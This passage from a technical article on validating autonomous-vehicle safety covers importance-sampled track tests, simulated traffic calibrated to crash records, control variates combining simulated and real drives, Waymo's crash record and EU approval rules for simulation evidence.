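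Track testing is also slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

### A real car among simulated vehicles

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put a real Lincoln running Autoware on an empty track and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The car received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and the simulated vehicles reacted to the real car's movements.

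The researchers used importance sampling. Most simulated vehicles drove normally, but at critical moments a trained neural network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous manoeuvre.

The method was first checked entirely in simulation. On a two-lane motorway, about one 400-metre test in 6 million ended in a crash under normal simulated traffic. Narrowing the confidence interval to a relative half-width of 30 per cent took about 190 million tests with normal traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The two estimates agreed, but the normal-traffic estimate was based on only about 37 crashes, which gives it a relative error of about 16 per cent.

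On the tracks, the same precision took 156 tests on a motorway loop and 117 on an urban course. Feng and colleagues calculate that it would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests in normal traffic. If that precision needs about 30 crashes, as it did in the simulation, the crash probabilities were roughly 1.2 and 1.4 per million tests. Tests with a real car can therefore estimate probabilities this small, at least for crashes with simulated traffic.

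The more than 100,000-fold reduction in track driving came partly from easier conditions. The researchers replaced their detailed traffic model with a simpler one because the detailed model would still have required about 10,000 loops. They also could not drive 21 million ordinary loops to check the result, so a kind of crash that the trained traffic never produced would have gone unnoticed.

The test used real tyres, brakes, steering and onboard computers, which removes several sources of simulator error. It did not test perception, because the car received the positions of other vehicles directly. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash rate in their simulated traffic. This does not show that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

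Importance sampling suits this setup better than trajectory splitting, because each test starts afresh and testers cannot copy the state of a moving car partway through. Splitting over scenario settings would be possible, but it would require thousands of repeated runs, which would take far longer than 156 tests.

### Fitting simulated traffic to crash records

In October 2026, a group led by the University of Michigan published a two-part assessment that links simulated traffic to crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* reports the results. The simulated drivers imitate recorded human driving, but the recordings contain too few crashes to show how drivers cause them, so the researchers added human error. At each step, a simulated driver has a small probability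 of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a set time.

They then adjusted how often each kind of error occurs until the simulated crashes matched the records. If Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and Iᵢ is the factor by which they multiply that error's probability, the simulated frequency of type k is

R̂ₖ = Σ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ, summed over the errors i.

An optimization program finds the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that minimize the total difference between R̂ₖ and the recorded frequency Rₖ across all crash types. The researchers then run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment.

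The final model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was also similar. Unlike replay, this comparison includes rare events, because public crash records cover far more miles than any test fleet. But the researchers had adjusted the model to match crash frequencies, so the agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. A harder test would be to predict crashes in a city whose records were not used to fit the model.

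Even a simulator that matches the human crash rate perfectly could still be wrong about the automated car's. Suppose drivers in one model often overlook a neighbouring vehicle for one second, while drivers in another do so rarely but for five seconds. Both models could produce three crashes per million miles among human drivers. An automated car that can avoid a vehicle drifting towards it for one second, but not for five, would have very different crash rates in the two models.

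### What the assessment found

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the software that Feng and colleagues had used. One part of their evaluation resembled a driving test of 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For each skill, they generated cases of low, medium and high risk and ran each case three times. Autoware failed a skill if it had a single collision, and it passed six of the 14. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, but it had a collision in 79 per cent of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

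The stated confidence in a pass, such as 95 per cent, depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The harder the case, the narrower the range of cases that count as similar. This assumption may be reasonable for a smooth problem, but for a controller with an irregular failure region, such as the MountainCar network, the stated confidence could be much too high.

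The other part estimates a crash rate in continuous traffic, again with importance sampling. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, the estimated rate for Autoware was one crash every 332 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate and fairly close to the one crash per 240 miles in the earlier *TeraSim* study. As in that study, the rate excludes crashes caused by faulty perception. The laps also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a small roundabout, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

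The track tests were small. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 used its own sensors and passed all ten cases, which covered two skills. A Lincoln running Autoware drove several laps among simulated vehicles and crashed in various ways, as it had in the simulation, but the researchers give no crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) appears to be an earlier version of the assessment, so the tested software may be considerably older than the publication date suggests.

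### Near misses as a check on the levels

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a tester can compare splitting's results at the earlier levels with recorded driving.

The invented lane-change example has six levels, with a chance of 0.1 at each. A million recorded lane changes would include about 100,000 that came within 4 seconds of a collision, 10,000 within 2.5 seconds, 1,000 within 1.5 seconds and 100 within 0.8 seconds. About ten would come within 0.4 seconds, and one within 0.1 seconds. The recordings would therefore give each of the first four chances to within about 10 per cent, but the relative error would be about 30 per cent for the fifth and 95 per cent for the last.

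This comparison would show at which level the simulator starts to become inaccurate, which a single crash rate can't show. It would not check the final step from a very near miss to a collision, and it would miss crashes that give no warning in the score, such as blind-spot crashes. The recordings have to come from the policy under test, because another driver would get into different near misses.

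### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated runs are cheap and real ones are trustworthy, so it makes sense to combine them. Luo and colleagues use a standard statistical technique called *control variates*. Let Fᵢ be the result of real drive i and Gᵢ the result of the same drive in simulation, for n paired drives. Let G′ⱼ be the results of k further drives that are only simulated. The estimate of the real average is

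μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ,

where β controls how much weight the simulation gets. The paired drives measure how far the simulation is off, and the extra simulated drives reduce the random error. For a fixed β, the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is biased, provided that both sets of drives come from the same mix of conditions. With the best choice of β, its variance is

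(1/n) × ( 1 − ρ² k/(k + n) ) × Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones reduced the variance by 83 per cent. Without the simulator, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives.

The technique works here because every drive contributes information about an average distance. When the result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and failures are one in a million, nearly every result is zero. With 1,000 paired drives, there is at least a 99.8 per cent chance that none fails on the road or in simulation. The first sum is then zero, and the estimate is β times the simulated failure probability. The tester also has to choose β, because it depends on how real and simulated failures vary together, which can't be estimated from drives without failures.

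The technique works with enough real drives. If simulation is unlimited, the squared relative error is about (1 − ρ²)/(np). When failures are equally rare on the road and in simulation, ρ is almost exactly the share of real failures that also occur in simulation. The table shows the number of paired drives needed for a 10 per cent relative error at a failure probability of one in a million.

| Share of real failures that also fail in simulation | Paired real drives needed |
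|---|---|
| None | 100 million |
| 60 per cent | 64 million |
| 90 per cent | 19 million |
| 99.5 per cent | 1 million |

In the track test by Fremont and colleagues, the correlation between unsafe runs in simulation and on the track works out to about 0.6. A large fleet could complete the million ten-second drives in the last row, which would take about 2,800 hours of driving. But the tester would need to know that the simulator reproduces 99.5 per cent of real failures, and establishing that would take hundreds of real failures.

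A few real runs can help only if the tester makes a further assumption, for example that real failures happen only in situations where the simulator shows at least a near miss. Track tests of those situations could then correct the estimate, because b would be zero in all other situations. That assumption may be plausible for a car following a lorry, but it is a poor one for failures caused by anything the simulator leaves out. Luo and colleagues limit their method to average performance and leave extreme outcomes to future work.

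### What 271 million miles can show

Real driving is the only check that includes everything. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. The counts below are calculated from the published differences and percentages. The last column gives the relative random error in Waymo's crash rate, roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes.

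| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Relative error in Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 7 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 11 per cent |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 58 per cent |

The record is strong evidence that these cars crash less often than human drivers on these streets. Even for serious injuries, where the count is only three, the 95 per cent interval extends only to 8.8, far below the human benchmark of 58. The record is a much weaker check on a simulator, because a simulator has to predict Waymo's own rate. Any prediction from 0.6 to 8.8 serious-injury crashes would be consistent with the record, and the top of that range is about 14 times the bottom.

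Common crash types give a sharper test. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. A simulator that predicted equal reductions for both types would clearly be wrong. The record is only now becoming informative about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it matched the 2013 human rate, and Waymo's total is almost exactly that. Waymo also doesn't list deaths separately from serious injuries.

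The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo uses a separate safety process to decide whether each new release is ready, and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards. If the current release had driven 20 million miles, we would expect 0.2 serious crashes at the fleet's average rate. A release with five times that crash rate would still have a 33 per cent chance of having none over the same distance.

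Outside researchers have found a similar overall advantage. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, however, they had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

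Such comparisons are possible only because Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that other companies don't publish their mileage voluntarily. The federal reporting order also changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so researchers who compare crashes from before and after the change have to allow for different reporting rules.

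### What rules ask of simulation evidence

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it lets manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence if they can show that their tools are credible. Manufacturers have to explain what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real measurements, whether the software is correct, whether the people using it are competent and whether the tools suit their purpose. Manufacturers also have to provide a sensitivity analysis and describe the remaining uncertainty. United Nations guidelines for testing automated driving take the same general approach.

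These requirements are sensible, but a simulator can pass a test of accuracy in ordinary driving and still be badly wrong about rare failures. The EU regulation includes an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but it lets manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and does not require splitting or any other rare-event method.

To support that limit with 95 per cent confidence from road testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Waymo's whole record amounts to about 11 million hours, assuming an average of 25 miles per hour. A manufacturer that wants to show before launch that it has met the limit therefore has to rely partly on simulation, even though road data provide little check on the simulator at rates this low.
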